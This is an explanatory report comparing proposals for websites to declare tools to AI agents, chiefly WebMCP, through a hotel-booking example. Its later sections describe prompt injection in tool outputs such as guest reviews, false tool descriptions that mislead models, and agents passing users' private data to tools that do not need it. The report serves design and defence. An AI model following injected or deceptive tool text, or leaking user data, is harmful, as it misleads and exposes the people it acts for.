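A developer who writes a contract has to decide how much each tool should do, which Schultze and colleagues describe as a dilemma. Low-level tools that copy single clicks are easy to maintain but save an agent little work, while high-level tools that complete a whole task are fast but fail when a user wants something the developer did not foresee. A tool called book_cheapest_refundable_room would suit the guest with the €150 limit, but not a guest who also wants a bath.

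Lou and colleagues are less worried about low-level tools. They found that small and medium-sized functions worked well if agents could combine them and they together covered what users commonly wanted. Agents given the human-written functions used two or more of them in 52% of tasks. Many of the elaborate functions that a model had written went unused. Lou and colleagues recommend that functions handle predictable operations and leave judgement to the agent.

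The size of a tool also affects who makes the decisions. If a hotel offers separate tools for finding rooms, reading the terms and booking, the agent decides whether a room with a 48-hour limit on refunds still counts as refundable. A hotel that offers only book_cheapest_refundable_room makes that decision itself. A site owner who wants more control therefore has a reason to write larger tools, even where smaller ones would serve users better.

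The contract also has to be updated when the page changes. Schultze and colleagues warn that tools can stop matching a site as it changes, especially on large, old sites, and their three-day study could not measure that risk. If the hotel changes its cancellation limit from 48 to 72 hours and updates the visible notice but not the context element, an agent that relies on that element would give the guest the wrong deadline, an error it would have avoided by reading the page.

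The task-list demo avoids this problem because one function redraws the visible list and the context from the same data. *webMCP* (Perera, 2025) proposes an automatic check that rejects a change to a site if the declarations no longer match the page. Despite the similar name, Perera's proposal is separate from WebMCP, the draft browser interface led by Google and Microsoft.

### Terms that VOIX leaves out

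Besides names, inputs and a description of the page, a fuller contract would include three kinds of term that *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* borrows from programming. A precondition must be true before an action can succeed, such as the room still being free. A postcondition is true afterwards, such as the guest having a booking for one night at €142. An invariant is something the action leaves unchanged, such as the guest's other bookings. The paper adds authority, which determines on whose behalf an agent acts and for what purpose. It also argues that an uncertain agent should prefer reversible actions, which it can do only if the contract identifies them.

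These terms are harder to write for a website than for an ordinary program because an agent may not be able to see everything that affects the result. Another guest might also take the last room after the agent checks availability but before it books.

*Web$hell* (2026) focuses on how a contract presents information. In its scheme, each item has an address that agents can use to refer to it, a value, and a link to whatever gives the value meaning. The hotel's €142 price would be linked to the double room and to the loyalty membership it requires, so an agent would be less likely to report it as a price open to anyone.

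Perera's proposal adds security rules to a list of the page's fields and buttons. The list can include the permissions a request needs and how many requests an agent should make per minute, and it is digitally signed so that an agent can detect tampering. In Perera's tests, the list cut token use by about two thirds but made simple logins take about 20% longer. The test pages contained only 1,390 to 3,228 tokens, compared with the 10,000 to 100,000 that Perera calls typical.

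### Who writes the contract and who maintains it

VOIX leaves both jobs to the site's developers. Each hotel would choose and name its own tools, so an agent would have to work out that book_room on one site does the same thing as reserve_stay on another. Two other proposals divide the work differently.

Lù and colleagues propose an Agentic Web Interface, a version of a website designed for agents. A working group of machine learning experts would set the standard, including a shared set of actions that behave the same way on every site. Website developers would build and maintain the interface. Lù and colleagues illustrate the need for shared actions with two code-hosting services, GitHub and GitLab. To fetch a file through MCP, an agent has to give GitHub the project's owner and name, but it may have to give GitLab a project ID.

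The evidence for a shared vocabulary is mixed. Steiner and colleagues also tested NLWeb, an interface through which all four shops described their products in the same terms. Agents used about half as many tokens with NLWeb as with the shops' separate MCP functions, but completed only slightly more tasks (64% compared with 62%). The models tested coped fairly well with different vocabularies, and newer ones may do better. A common standard could also limit site owners. For example, it might not include an action for renting a hotel room by the hour.

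Agentic Web Interfaces would give owners some powers that VOIX does not. An owner could limit what agents see and do, and require a user's confirmation before an agent deletes an account. A queue could cap the number of agents on the site at once to protect human visitors from the extra traffic. Lù and colleagues think this would give owners a reason to adopt the interface. They deliberately offer no prototype, so nobody has tested whether it would.

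*Position* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contract made of "web verbs", which are functions with defined inputs, structured results and documented behaviour. A verb's author can also attach preconditions, postconditions and rules. The paper's example verb for Google Maps takes a starting point and a destination and returns the travel time, distance and route. To do this, a script types both places into the ordinary website, selects driving and reads the answer from the page. An agent can combine verbs in a short program instead of deciding on one click at a time.

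In one test by Jiang and colleagues, agents had to rank hotels in Anchorage by their total distance from a set of museums. The agent with verbs wrote a program that looked up the distance from each hotel to each museum and added them up. An agent that clicked through Google Maps instead used the length of a single route through the museums, which gave a plausible but wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues say that agents using verbs completed all of the more than 100 complex tasks they tested. But the researchers wrote the verbs themselves, and they compared them with a clicking agent on only two selected tasks.

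The table compares the three proposals.

| | VOIX | Agentic Web Interface | Web verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the actions | Each site's developers | A working group | Whoever writes the verb |
| Who writes the code | Each site's developers | Each site's developers | The site, a third party or a community |
| Who maintains it | Each site's developers | Each site's developers | Whoever publishes the verb |
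| What exists so far | A Chrome extension and six applications | Design principles | Verbs for more than ten sites |

Because a verb can operate the ordinary website, an outsider can write one without the owner's help. Jiang and colleagues see this as a way to start before many owners take part, and expect some sites to replace popular community verbs with official ones. They also suggest that sites mark important page elements with locators that stay the same through redesigns, so that verbs keep working. The owner would then have a duty to keep those locators stable for outsiders who may never have asked permission.

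For site owners, web verbs could therefore recreate the problem that VOIX tries to solve. A volunteer could publish a book_room verb that never opens the cancellation terms, and agents from several providers might come to depend on it. Jiang and colleagues want each domain to control the names of its own verbs, as in amazon.com::addToCart, which would help users recognise the official version. But the hotel would have to write and maintain that version, and a family-run one might well leave that to the volunteer.

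## How does the WebMCP browser proposal work?

With WebMCP, the Google and Microsoft draft, each site's developers write their own tools, as they do with VOIX. Unlike with VOIX, the browser itself keeps the list of a page's tools and runs them on request, so any agent connected to the browser can use them. The draft specification compares such a page to an MCP server, a program that offers functions to a model, except that these functions run inside the page the user has open.

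Nolan, Walderman and Lee (2025) proposed an early version at Microsoft, in which web pages define tools in JavaScript, the programming language that pages run. The work then moved to a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops many of the web's standards. The group's draft is not a W3C standard or on the track to become one.

The interface has changed several times since. Nabors (2026) writes in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* that the group cut two methods in March 2026, replaced a third a few weeks later and then moved the whole interface from the browser's `navigator` object to its `document` object. MCP Playground, a site for developers, warns that code written before July 2026 looks for WebMCP in the wrong place.

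### A tool for the hotel

The hotel could declare its booking action as follows, using names from *Imperative API*, Google's documentation for Chrome (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026, updated in October).

```
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "book_room",
  description: "Book a room. Free cancellation until 48 hours " +
    "before arrival, then the full price is due.",
  inputSchema: {
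    type: "object",
    properties: {
      room: { type: "string", enum: ["single", "double"] },
      arrival: { type: "string", format: "date" },
      nights: { type: "integer" },
      insurance: { type: "boolean", description: "Adds €12" }
    },
    required: ["room", "arrival", "nights", "insurance"]
  },
  annotations: { consequentialHint: true },
  execute: async (input) => {
    const b = await hotel.book(input);
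    return `Booked for €${b.total}. Cancel free until ${b.deadline}.`;
  }
});
```

The model chooses a tool by its name and description. The input schema lists each input, its type and whether the agent must supply it. The last part, `execute`, is the function that performs the action. Here `hotel.book` stands for the code that already runs when a person presses "Book". Chromium's *Intent to Experiment*, the plan for testing WebMCP in Chrome, expresses the hope that most tools will be thin wrappers around such code, but lists duplicated work as a risk.

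This version has no pre-ticked insurance box. The `insurance` input is required, so the agent has to choose yes or no. The hotel could just as easily have made the input optional and written code that adds the €12 unless the agent refuses.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose a loyalty programme member has signed in to the hotel's site and asks an agent to book a refundable double room there for the night of 14 December, for under €150.

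1. As the page loads, its code calls `registerTool`, and the browser adds `book_room` to its list for that page.
2. The agent asks the browser for the list. It receives the tool's name, description, input schema and annotations, along with the address of the site that registered it. The list does not include the function's code.
3. The model picks `book_room` and fills in the inputs: `{"room": "double", "arrival": "2026-12-14", "nights": 1, "insurance": false}`.
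4. The agent sees that the hotel has marked the tool as consequential and asks the user to confirm.
5. The browser runs the hotel's function in the open page. The hotel's server recognises the member's session and books the room at €142.
6. The function returns the total and the cancellation deadline, 12 December, and the model uses them in its reply to the user.

The agent needs to know the price before step 3, but `book_room` doesn't provide it. Klepper and Beaufort don't describe an equivalent of VOIX's context element, so the agent would have to read the price on the page or get it from another tool, such as a `find_rooms` tool that the hotel could declare to return each room's price and terms.

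The function has the same access as the page's other code. Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) points out that tools do not bypass a site's login or permission checks. The guest therefore gets the member rate only if the agent works in a browser where the guest has signed in.

A real booking could run into two problems. If the user stops the agent during step 5, the browser sends the function a cancellation signal, but the hotel's developers have to write the code that responds to it. If the server has already made the booking, it won't undo it automatically. The second problem occurs if the function sends the browser to a new confirmation page. The call then returns an empty result, so the agent has to read that page to find out whether the booking went through.

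### The form version and the submit button

A site can also turn an ordinary web form into a tool without writing any JavaScript. The developer adds the attributes `toolname` and `tooldescription` to the form, and the browser works out the input schema from the form's fields. The browser takes each field's description from an optional `toolparamdescription` attribute or, if there isn't one, from the field's visible label (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026, *Declarative API*). A hotel with a well-labelled booking form would need to add little beyond the two form attributes.

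When an agent calls a form tool, the browser brings the form into focus and fills in the fields while the user watches. By default, the user must then press the submit button. If the developer adds the `toolautosubmit` attribute, the browser submits the form itself as soon as the fields are filled in. The hotel might use that attribute on its search form but not on its booking form, so that guests see the dates, the price and the insurance box before they commit.

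The form version also lets the hotel detect when an agent has triggered a form, because the submit event then carries a flag called `agentInvoked`. The page's code can use the flag to respond differently, for example by returning a short text result to the model instead of a new page. The flag doesn't identify the company that supplied the agent.

The form-based version is less settled than the JavaScript one. According to *WebMCP: web pages as tools for agents*, an unofficial guide last checked in November 2026, the specification defines only the JavaScript interface, and the group is still exploring forms.

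### Four annotations

Unlike VOIX, WebMCP lets developers add annotations that describe a tool's behavior to agents. All of them are off by default.

- `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that only looks something up, such as `find_rooms`. An agent can call it without worrying about side effects.
- `untrustedContentHint` marks a tool whose output includes text the site did not write. The hotel should set it on a tool that returns guest reviews, since a review could contain a prompt injection.
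- `consequentialHint` marks a tool with significant or irreversible effects, such as `book_room`. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends it for bookings and money transfers so that the agent or the browser can ask the user first.
- `debugging`, available from Chrome 156, marks a tool meant for developers, so that ordinary agents can leave it out.

The annotations are hints to the agent, and the agent's provider can add its own rules. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that ChatGPT's usual confirmation steps also apply to site tools, and that no instruction from a website or its tools can authorise a purchase or other sensitive action. ChatGPT would therefore still ask for confirmation if a hotel left out `consequentialHint`. With an agent that has weaker rules, the hotel's annotation could determine whether the agent asks for confirmation.

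A tool cannot yet reliably pause during a call to ask the user a question. The hotel might want to do this if the last €142 room sold in the meantime and only a €158 room remained. Nabors reported in September that the draft included a method for this, `requestUserInteraction()`, but did not yet specify how browsers should implement it.

### How long a tool lasts, and who can see it

A tool belongs to the page that registered it and disappears when the user moves to another page or closes the tab. The next page has to register its own tools. An agent has to open a page before it can learn what tools the page offers, so an agent comparing forty hotels still has to load each hotel's site.

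A page's code can add and remove tools while the page is open. The hotel could register `book_room` only after the guest has chosen dates. From Chrome 153 on, a page can remove a tool without interrupting a call already running.

Suppose the hotel's booking form comes from another company and sits in a frame, a separate web page displayed inside the hotel's own. A frame from another site can register tools only if the hotel adds `allow="tools"` to the frame's code. Even then, a chat assistant running on the hotel's page could not see the booking company's tools by default. The booking company would have to name the hotel's address when it registered them, and the assistant would have to request tools from the booking company's address.

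These rules keep an advertisement in a frame from quietly offering its own tools, but they put small businesses at a disadvantage. OpenAI says ChatGPT does not currently support tools that come only from embedded content. A family-run hotel that rents its booking form from another company might have no booking tool that ChatGPT can use, even if both companies have done the necessary work.

### What the hotel decides and what the agent decides

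WebMCP lets a site owner, such as a hotel, control a tool's content, but the agent still controls when to use the tool and what to do with the result.

| Stage | The hotel decides | The agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an action | Which actions to declare | Whether to call a tool or click through the page |
| Filling in the inputs | Which inputs are required and which values are valid | Which values to send |
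| Approval | Which tools to mark as consequential | Whether to ask the user, within the provider's rules |
| Carrying out the action | Which steps the code performs | Whether to cancel the call |
| Reporting | What the result says | What to tell the user |

WebMCP helps the hotel most with the booking itself. With `book_room`, the hotel's code checks the date and applies the member rate, so the agent doesn't risk misreading a calendar. The hotel can also include the 48-hour limit in every result.

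Microsoft says that WebMCP does not prevent an agent from using a site's other controls, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT may fall back on ordinary browsing when no suitable tool is available. If a hotel declares `find_rooms` but deliberately leaves out `book_room`, an agent can still press the "Book" button.

Users also get a little control. ChatGPT's built-in browser shows an arrow in the address bar when a page offers tools. Clicking the arrow lists the tools and shows which ones can make changes. Users can also turn off site tools.

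### Cloudflare's switch

Other companies can do some of the work of writing tools for a site. Cloudflare delivers web pages for many site owners, so traffic passes through its servers on the way to the visitor. In *Give any website a WebMCP interface*, Rowe announces a preview of a service that adds WebMCP tools to these pages. The site owner turns on a setting, and Cloudflare inserts one line of code into each page before sending it on. That line loads a script, which registers the tools if the visitor's browser supports WebMCP and otherwise does nothing.

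The preview includes two sets of tools, both on by default. The first reads the provenance information attached to images, such as the software that made a picture and the signer's name. The second is for sites that already run an MCP server. Cloudflare's script gets the list of functions from that server and registers each one as a tool on the page. When an agent calls one, the script passes the call to the server using the visitor's signed-in session.

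If a hotel has no MCP server, the switch would let agents inspect its photographs but not book a room, so "any website" in the title means less than it seems to. Cloudflare would have written the tools for inspecting photographs, although the hotel would have chosen to publish them.

If the hotel has an MCP server, each function's name, description and inputs come directly from it. The hotel's developers or its booking software supplier might have written the server, possibly for a different use, such as an assistant for hotel staff. The hotel would therefore need to check that each function is suitable for guests.

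Rowe's sample code copies each function's name, description and inputs, but not its annotations. If the finished service works the same way, the agent would receive `book_room` with `consequentialHint` switched off, even if the hotel's developers had labelled the function correctly on the server.

It could become harder to tell who wrote the information an agent receives. Rowe says that later sets of tools may use Cloudflare's AI services, for example to summarise a site's contents. An agent would then get Cloudflare's summary of the hotel through a tool that appears to be the hotel's, because Cloudflare serves the script from the hotel's address. Unlike the volunteer who publishes a web verb, Cloudflare has the owner's permission. But an owner who turns on the setting and never reads the tools doesn't know what they have agreed to, and guests would reasonably hold the hotel responsible if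 the summary were wrong.

### Where WebMCP works in December 2026

WebMCP is still experimental. Chrome has offered it through an origin trial, in which a site registers with Google and gets a code that turns the feature on for its visitors. PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers' hands at last* (2026) dates the announcement to 19 May. Chromium planned to run the trial in versions 149 to 156 and release the feature to all sites in version 157.

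Chrome Platform Status' *Chrome 156 Release Notes* (2026) scheduled that last trial version for 20 October. The unofficial guide still listed Chrome under origin trials on 5 November, so the general release may have been delayed.

Chrome's support for tools also doesn't guarantee that an agent will call them. Google's demonstration page, *WebMCP — Give agents tools, not DOM*, says that a browser extension "or, eventually, the browser itself" passes the tools to the agent.

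Microsoft Edge also has a trial. The unofficial guide lists Edge 150 as the starting version, but Microsoft's own page, dated 2 December, lists version 159 or later. The guide also lists experimental support in the Brave browser's assistant and planned support in Meta's display glasses, but no support in Firefox or Safari.

ChatGPT is the clearest case of a major provider's agent using WebMCP. The built-in browser in its desktop app finds a page's tools automatically and uses one when it matches the user's request. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT's Browser* reported that the feature required the GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra model and was not available in workspaces for large companies or universities. The feature does not work when ChatGPT operates the user's Chrome.

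There is much less evidence of use on live sites. Web Platform DX's *Form-associated WebMCP attributes* shows the form version on fewer than one in 200,000 page loads in June 2026 (listed as about 0.000%, after rounding). This figure excludes tools written in JavaScript and dates from only weeks after Google announced the trial.

The live tools that developers have described mostly search for information. A web standards reference site, for instance, registers tools that search its articles and list its topics. The Swiss web agency Liip, which sells a chatbot that supports WebMCP, tried questions about recycling collections and air quality in Zurich. In *ChatGPT now speaks WebMCP*, Liip admits that these examples are not groundbreaking and hopes sites will add tools for tasks such as filling a shopping cart.

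Use may have grown since then. Nabors says that in September OpenAI and partners including Google Chrome, Cloudflare and Shopify ran a competition for sites that use WebMCP. React, Angular and Vue, three popular toolkits for building websites, have added experimental support. Developers who already use one of them can add a tool with little extra code, which probably matters more for adoption than the competition does.

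### Savings in tokens and time

WebMCP should save tokens and time because the agent takes fewer steps and reads less at each one. Booking a room by clicking might take six actions (choosing the room, opening the calendar, picking the date, setting the number of nights, unticking the insurance and pressing "Book"), and the model may have to look at the page again before each one. With `find_rooms` and `book_room`, booking could take two calls. For each call, the model needs to read only a short list of tools and a short result, not a screenshot or a long stretch of HTML.

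Klepper (2026) says in Google's overview, *WebMCP*, that WebMCP can significantly improve agents' performance and reliability, but gives no figures. The demonstration page contrasts "~40+" page elements for an agent to read with three tools for it to call. Those numbers describe one small appointment widget built for the demonstration, and do not measure how many tokens or seconds an agent saved.

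The most precise figures associated with the name WebMCP come from a separate proposal, Perera's webMCP. Perera compared it with ordinary page code over 1,890 calls to commercial models.

| Task | Tokens with page code | Tokens with webMCP | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 3,228 | 692 | 13.1% faster |
| Logging in | 1,390 | 646 | 19.8% slower |
| Pages that change as they load | 2,318 | 676 | 1.5% faster |

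The average cost per test fell by 53%, from $0.0110 to $0.0051, and the quality score fell from 98.8% to 97.9%. Token use dropped sharply, but the tests were only slightly faster. However, Perera was testing a shorter way to describe a page, whereas the browser proposal should save time mainly by replacing several clicks with one call.

Steiner and colleagues' mock shops are a closer comparison to WebMCP. Functions cut the average time per task there by almost four fifths, but the shops offered them through separate servers rather than through a page open in a browser, as WebMCP does.

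Lou and colleagues, who found that functions raised token use, also counted the steps agents took in three systems. Functions reduced the number of steps in only one, WALT, which had a few functions per website, most of them simple. The system with by far the largest library needed more steps with functions than without. WebMCP's rule that tools belong to a single page should help, because an agent on the hotel's booking page would see two or three tools instead of hundreds.

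Chromium planned to collect data during the Chrome trial on how often agents call tools and how long the calls take. If Google publishes those figures, they would be the first in this group to come from WebMCP itself on working websites.

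## Does declaring tools give the site owner control over the agent?

A declared tool gives the hotel control over its own code, but the agent still decides whether to call the tool and how to interpret its description. The agent also cannot reliably check that the description is true, which is a danger mainly to the user.

### An agent can ignore the tool

WebMCP leaves a site's other controls open to agents, so an agent can skip `book_room` and click "Book" instead. The hotel can't prevent this by removing the button, because guests who book for themselves still need it. Microsoft tells developers to keep such controls available, so that the site works without WebMCP or an agent.

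Suppose the hotel returns the cancellation deadline with every `book_room` call because guests keep missing it. An agent that fills in the ordinary form and clicks "Book" never receives that result. The hotel may not notice, since the `agentInvoked` flag marks only forms that an agent submits through a tool.

Researchers have hardly tested which route agents choose on websites when both are available. The closest evidence comes from *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which compared agents on a single software task. In one part of the study, only six of 21 runs relied exclusively on the tools the researchers had attached. Agents may behave differently on websites, but this result is a reason not to assume they will use a tool just because it is available.

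Cost should push agents towards using declared tools. nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026) tested ten combinations of model and method on 49 tasks across eight sites. Agents with declared tools succeeded in 97% of attempts, compared with 84% to 94% for agents that worked from screenshots or the page's structure. nekuda supports WebMCP, so it had an interest in the outcome. The table groups results by task length and counts a task as solved if a method succeeded in most of its attempts.

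| Type of task | Tasks | Solved with tools | Solved through the page | Cost through the page, compared with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question (1–2 steps) | 21 | 105 of 105 | 92 of 105 | 6.0 times |
| Short action (3–5 steps) | 16 | 80 of 80 | 75 of 80 | 7.8 times |
| Long action (6–10 steps) | 8 | 40 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 10.4 times |
| Transaction (8–15 steps) | 4 | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 11.7 times |

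Agents with tools cost much less throughout but were no more successful on transactions, and all five methods that used tools failed at the same transaction. The task most like the hotel's was booking a haircut with a named stylist at the earliest free time. Agents with tools took 9 to 15 seconds and succeeded in 20 of 21 runs. Agents working from screenshots took 44 to 117 seconds but succeeded in all 15 runs, while those that read the page's structure succeeded in only 7 of 12. An agent that ignores `book_room` is therefore slower and more expensive, but it can often still make the booking.

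The hotel can apply the same rules to both routes by enforcing them in the code behind both. In one nekuda task, agents were told to order five tickets for an event that allowed four per order, or else to report the limit and stop. The agents reported the limit in all 48 runs, whichever method they used.

An approval step is harder to enforce. On a Cloudflare demonstration site, an agent searches for hotels and starts a booking. The last tool, `complete_booking`, then waits until the user presses "Confirm Reservation" on the page. There is no settled method for pausing a call, but this workaround lets the site decide when to pause. However, the button is an ordinary part of the page, so an agent that can click could presumably press it too, unless its provider forbids that.

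### The agent still has to interpret the description

An agent that does use a tool has to pick the right one from its name and description. In *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, slides for the W3C, Microsoft engineer Huang (2025) gives the example of a shop tool called `finalizeCart`, which could mean reviewing the cart or completing the purchase. If the user only wanted to look and the agent buys everything, the site owner can blame the agent for misreading the name, and the agent's provider can blame the site owner for choosing it. Huang adds that this isn't really a security problem. The hotel could cause the same confusion if its developers named a tool `confirm_room` and meant it to check that the room was still free.

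The wording of a tool's description can greatly affect how often an agent uses the tool. According to *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), some edits to a tool's description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use the tool up to ten times as often. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that models choose some tools more often than others that do the same job. Newer models may choose more consistently.

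This gives the hotel some influence. If it declared both `book_room` and a `book_package` tool that includes the €12 insurance, good wording might lead more agents to choose the package. But dishonest sites can use the same technique.

Many developers write very little in their tool descriptions. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools on MCP servers and classed 65% of the descriptions as basic. Only 7% included security restrictions or guidance against misuse, and only 325 of the tools had annotations. These weren't WebMCP tools, but if hotels' developers are as brief, agents will often have to guess whether a guest can cancel. WebMCP also omits MCP's "resources", which let a server supply background information (InfoQ, 2026). The hotel would have to fit its cancellation policy into a tool's description or result,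 or leave the agent to find it on the page.

A small model running on the user's device also might not understand the language in which a site describes its tools. The W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews proposed web features, raises this problem in *Incubation* (2026), its public record of the WebMCP review. A family-run hotel in Portugal, for example, might need English descriptions to reach agents that use such models.

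Marcos Cáceres, a member of the W3C TAG, worries that developers will tune their descriptions to particular models. He told the group about a demonstration in which the developer had written limits, such as the minimum and maximum for a number, into the tool's text when they belonged in HTML. If the hotel wrote "no more than 14 nights" only in a description, an agent could overlook it, whereas a limit in the booking code would hold regardless of what the agent understood.

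The hotel would also struggle to find out how well its tools worked. At an August meeting of the group that drafts WebMCP, Yoav Weiss, who is introducing it on Shopify's storefronts, asked how a site could learn whether users had achieved what they wanted. According to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), he said a site can measure some things, such as when an agent activates a tool. But developers also need to know which agents their visitors use, so that they can test with them, and whether an agent was confused. Dominic Farolino, who works on WebMCP at Google, suggested a separate reporting system covering everything agents do on a site, but the meeting did not settle the question.

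### False descriptions and planted text

The draft specification gives "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior". A hotel could describe a tool as checking availability when it actually makes a booking. The mismatch might be fraud, or a mistake by a developer who changed the code and forgot to update the description.

Annotations have the same weakness, because the site writes them. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* reports that, under MCP's specification, agent software should distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server. The Chrome team's advice to agent developers is less strict: assume that a WebMCP tool changes something unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly indicates otherwise (Google, 2026). This protects users when an honest site forgets an annotation, but a dishonest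 site can set the hint falsely. An agent that followed only this rule might call the hotel's supposed availability check without asking the user.

In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that false tool descriptions misled three models 59% of the time on average. Providers have since replaced those models, and a laboratory test can't measure how common hostile descriptions are on real sites.

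An honest site can also pass on hostile text, such as a prompt injection in a guest review. Marking the tool's output as untrusted helps only if the agent acts on the warning, and Google says no model can guarantee safety by itself.

Google therefore recommends protections around the model. Providers can restrict which other sites the agent contacts during a task, and use a second model, ideally one that hasn't seen the suspicious text, to check each planned call against the user's request. They can also reject any result above a set length, but this could hurt an honest hotel. If its tool returns forty room types with full terms for each, the provider might reject the whole result. The hotel can keep its results short, but it may not know the limit.

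Huang notes that the inputs an agent sends can also carry injected instructions into the site, especially if the site uses its own agent to process them. For example, a hotel that has a model read guests' special requests would need to treat those requests as untrusted.

### Questions the user never sees

As with VOIX, a site can also add inputs that a tool doesn't need. Huang starts from an example in an early version of the WebMCP proposal, in which an agent shopping for a dress supplies the user's size from stored information without the user mentioning it. The shop needs the size and price, but it could add inputs for age, location and pregnancy, and an agent might fill them in from what it knows about the user. The shop could then build a profile of a user who had never identified themselves.

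The hotel could add fields to `find_rooms` for the guest's age, home address and reason for travelling. A person filling in an ordinary form can see such questions and leave them blank or go elsewhere, but an agent using the tool may answer them without the user learning that the hotel asked.

Agents have shared too much personal data with tools. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B on 20 everyday requests, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office. Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls contained private information that the tool didn't need. When one request mentioned a cardiology appointment in Cleveland, the weather service needed only the city but received a street address and a note about the appointment. Explicit privacy instructions with examples reduced the share of calls containing unneeded private information to 36% for GPT-4o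 and 50% for Claude, but only to 76% for Llama. These models are well behind today's, so current rates may be lower.

Li and Xu also built software that rewrites a call before it leaves the agent, for example by replacing a hospital's address with the name of its city. In tests with the same models, the software reduced their measure of privacy cost by 81% to 92% without making the calls invalid. But it relies partly on the site's own declaration. Unless a tool's schema is more specific, the privacy measure treats required inputs as necessary and optional ones as unnecessary. A hotel could make "reason for travelling" harder to filter out by marking it as required.

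Companies often collect data for purposes as broad as "improving services". *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), which discusses WebMCP, argues that agents could instead limit data to what the user's task requires. But the agent has to work out that limit from an ordinary sentence, and it isn't always obvious. A request for a refundable room under €150 gives no reason to disclose anyone's age, while a request for a family room might require the children's ages.

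*Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) describes a related trap, an unnecessary box that asks again for details the user has already given. On the hotel's page, this might be a sign-up form for special offers next to the booking form, and a careful agent would leave the sign-up form empty.

### WebKit's case for better pages

In June 2026 WebKit, the team behind the browser engine in Apple's Safari, formally opposed WebMCP. hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes WebKit's main argument. WebKit argues that if agents find a site's actions hard to use, the page's semantics (the code that says what each element is and does) are incomplete. Developers should be able to fix this with HTML and ARIA, a set of attributes that describe elements to screen readers. WebKit doubts that a second description in JavaScript would make agents reliable, because they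 would still choose tools by interpreting ambiguous text.

If the day cells in a hotel calendar have no labels, adding them would help both blind guests and agents, whereas declaring a `book_room` tool would help only agents. *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (neilosman-com.pages.dev, 2026) finds the same problem in the WebMCP draft, whose sample `addToCart` tool contacts the shop's server directly and never touches the page. If keyboard users couldn't operate the shop's button before, the tool doesn't change that. The owner also has less reason to notice the problem, because agents' purchases now succeed.

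In *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, Grigsby (2026) quotes a broader objection from WebKit's Mike Wyrzykowski, who calls an agent "in effect, assistive technology" and concludes that it should operate a site as its user would, and that the site shouldn't treat it differently. Under that principle, the hotel would have less control over agents than WebMCP offers, because it couldn't give them a separate route with its own conditions.

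### Google's case for declared tools

In August, Farolino (2026) answered the critics by arguing that much of the industry has independently settled on a separate layer of callable actions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use MCP, and Microsoft and Google found that WebMCP worked far better for Copilot and Gemini than operating pages did. Apple's Siri controls Mac apps only through App Intents, a system of actions that each app declares, even though Mac apps have a reputation for good accessibility. Farolino asked the TAG for evidence that better HTML would be enough, if it meant to reject WebMCP for not relying on better HTML.

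The point about Siri is the hardest for WebKit to answer, because Apple chose declared actions on a system where it already had good semantics. The spread of MCP is weaker evidence, since many MCP servers connect models to services that have no web page to improve. Farolino gave no figures for Copilot or Gemini.

He also told the W3C TAG that sites in Chrome's trial had registered JavaScript tools about 172 million times and form-based ones about 20,000 times. He takes this as a sign that developers prefer JavaScript. But the figures count registrations rather than developers, and a page registers its tools each time it loads, so a few large platforms could account for most of the total. Shopify alone is adding tools to many shops.

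nekuda's test gives some support to each side. One task asked for all the services that a studio offered. Agents working from screenshots failed in all 15 attempts, but agents that read the page's structure succeeded in all 12, so the page already held the information in a usable form. Another task was to create a draft invoice. An agent that read only the accessibility tree failed all six attempts, while the agents with tools always succeeded.

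WebKit recommends improving the pages themselves, but none of the ten methods used improved pages. The repairs in *Affora* more than doubled agents' success, which suggests that ordinary pages have plenty of room for improvement. A fair test would improve the HTML on one copy of the same sites, declare tools on another, and run the same models on both. Until someone publishes such a test, neither side can show that its approach is enough.

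### Controls, tasks and a possible compromise

neilosman-com.pages.dev, which otherwise agrees with much of WebKit's case, points out that the accessibility tree describes controls rather than tasks, even on a perfectly labelled page. The tree can show a departure city field, a date picker and a passenger counter, but it can't represent booking a trip from Berlin to Amsterdam for one adult and two infants as a single action. The agent has to work out how to combine the controls itself.

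HTML could add descriptions of whole tasks, with names, inputs and side effects. But Idan Levin of nekuda told the W3C TAG that this would amount to rebuilding WebMCP inside HTML. In the same discussion, Weiss said he doesn't see how a standards group could define all the necessary tools in advance. Shopify's tools already search the catalogue, manage orders, show variants of a product and look up store policies, and other kinds of site need quite different tools.

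Relying on semantics can also cause problems for people with disabilities. Matthew Atkinson, a member of the W3C TAG, told the group that developers had already begun putting text for agents into ARIA attributes. Those attributes exist for assistive technology, so a screen reader may read the text aloud to a person.

The form-based version of WebMCP is an obvious compromise, because the browser builds the tool from a form that people also use. In June, Google asked WebKit whether it would accept WebMCP if that were the only version. Atkinson later asked why the group hadn't started with forms, since they are simpler and more predictable. Farolino replied that many tasks don't fit a form, such as filtering a list already on the page or adding an overlay in a picture editor. A design studio therefore couldn't rely on forms alone, though a hotel probably could for searching and booking.

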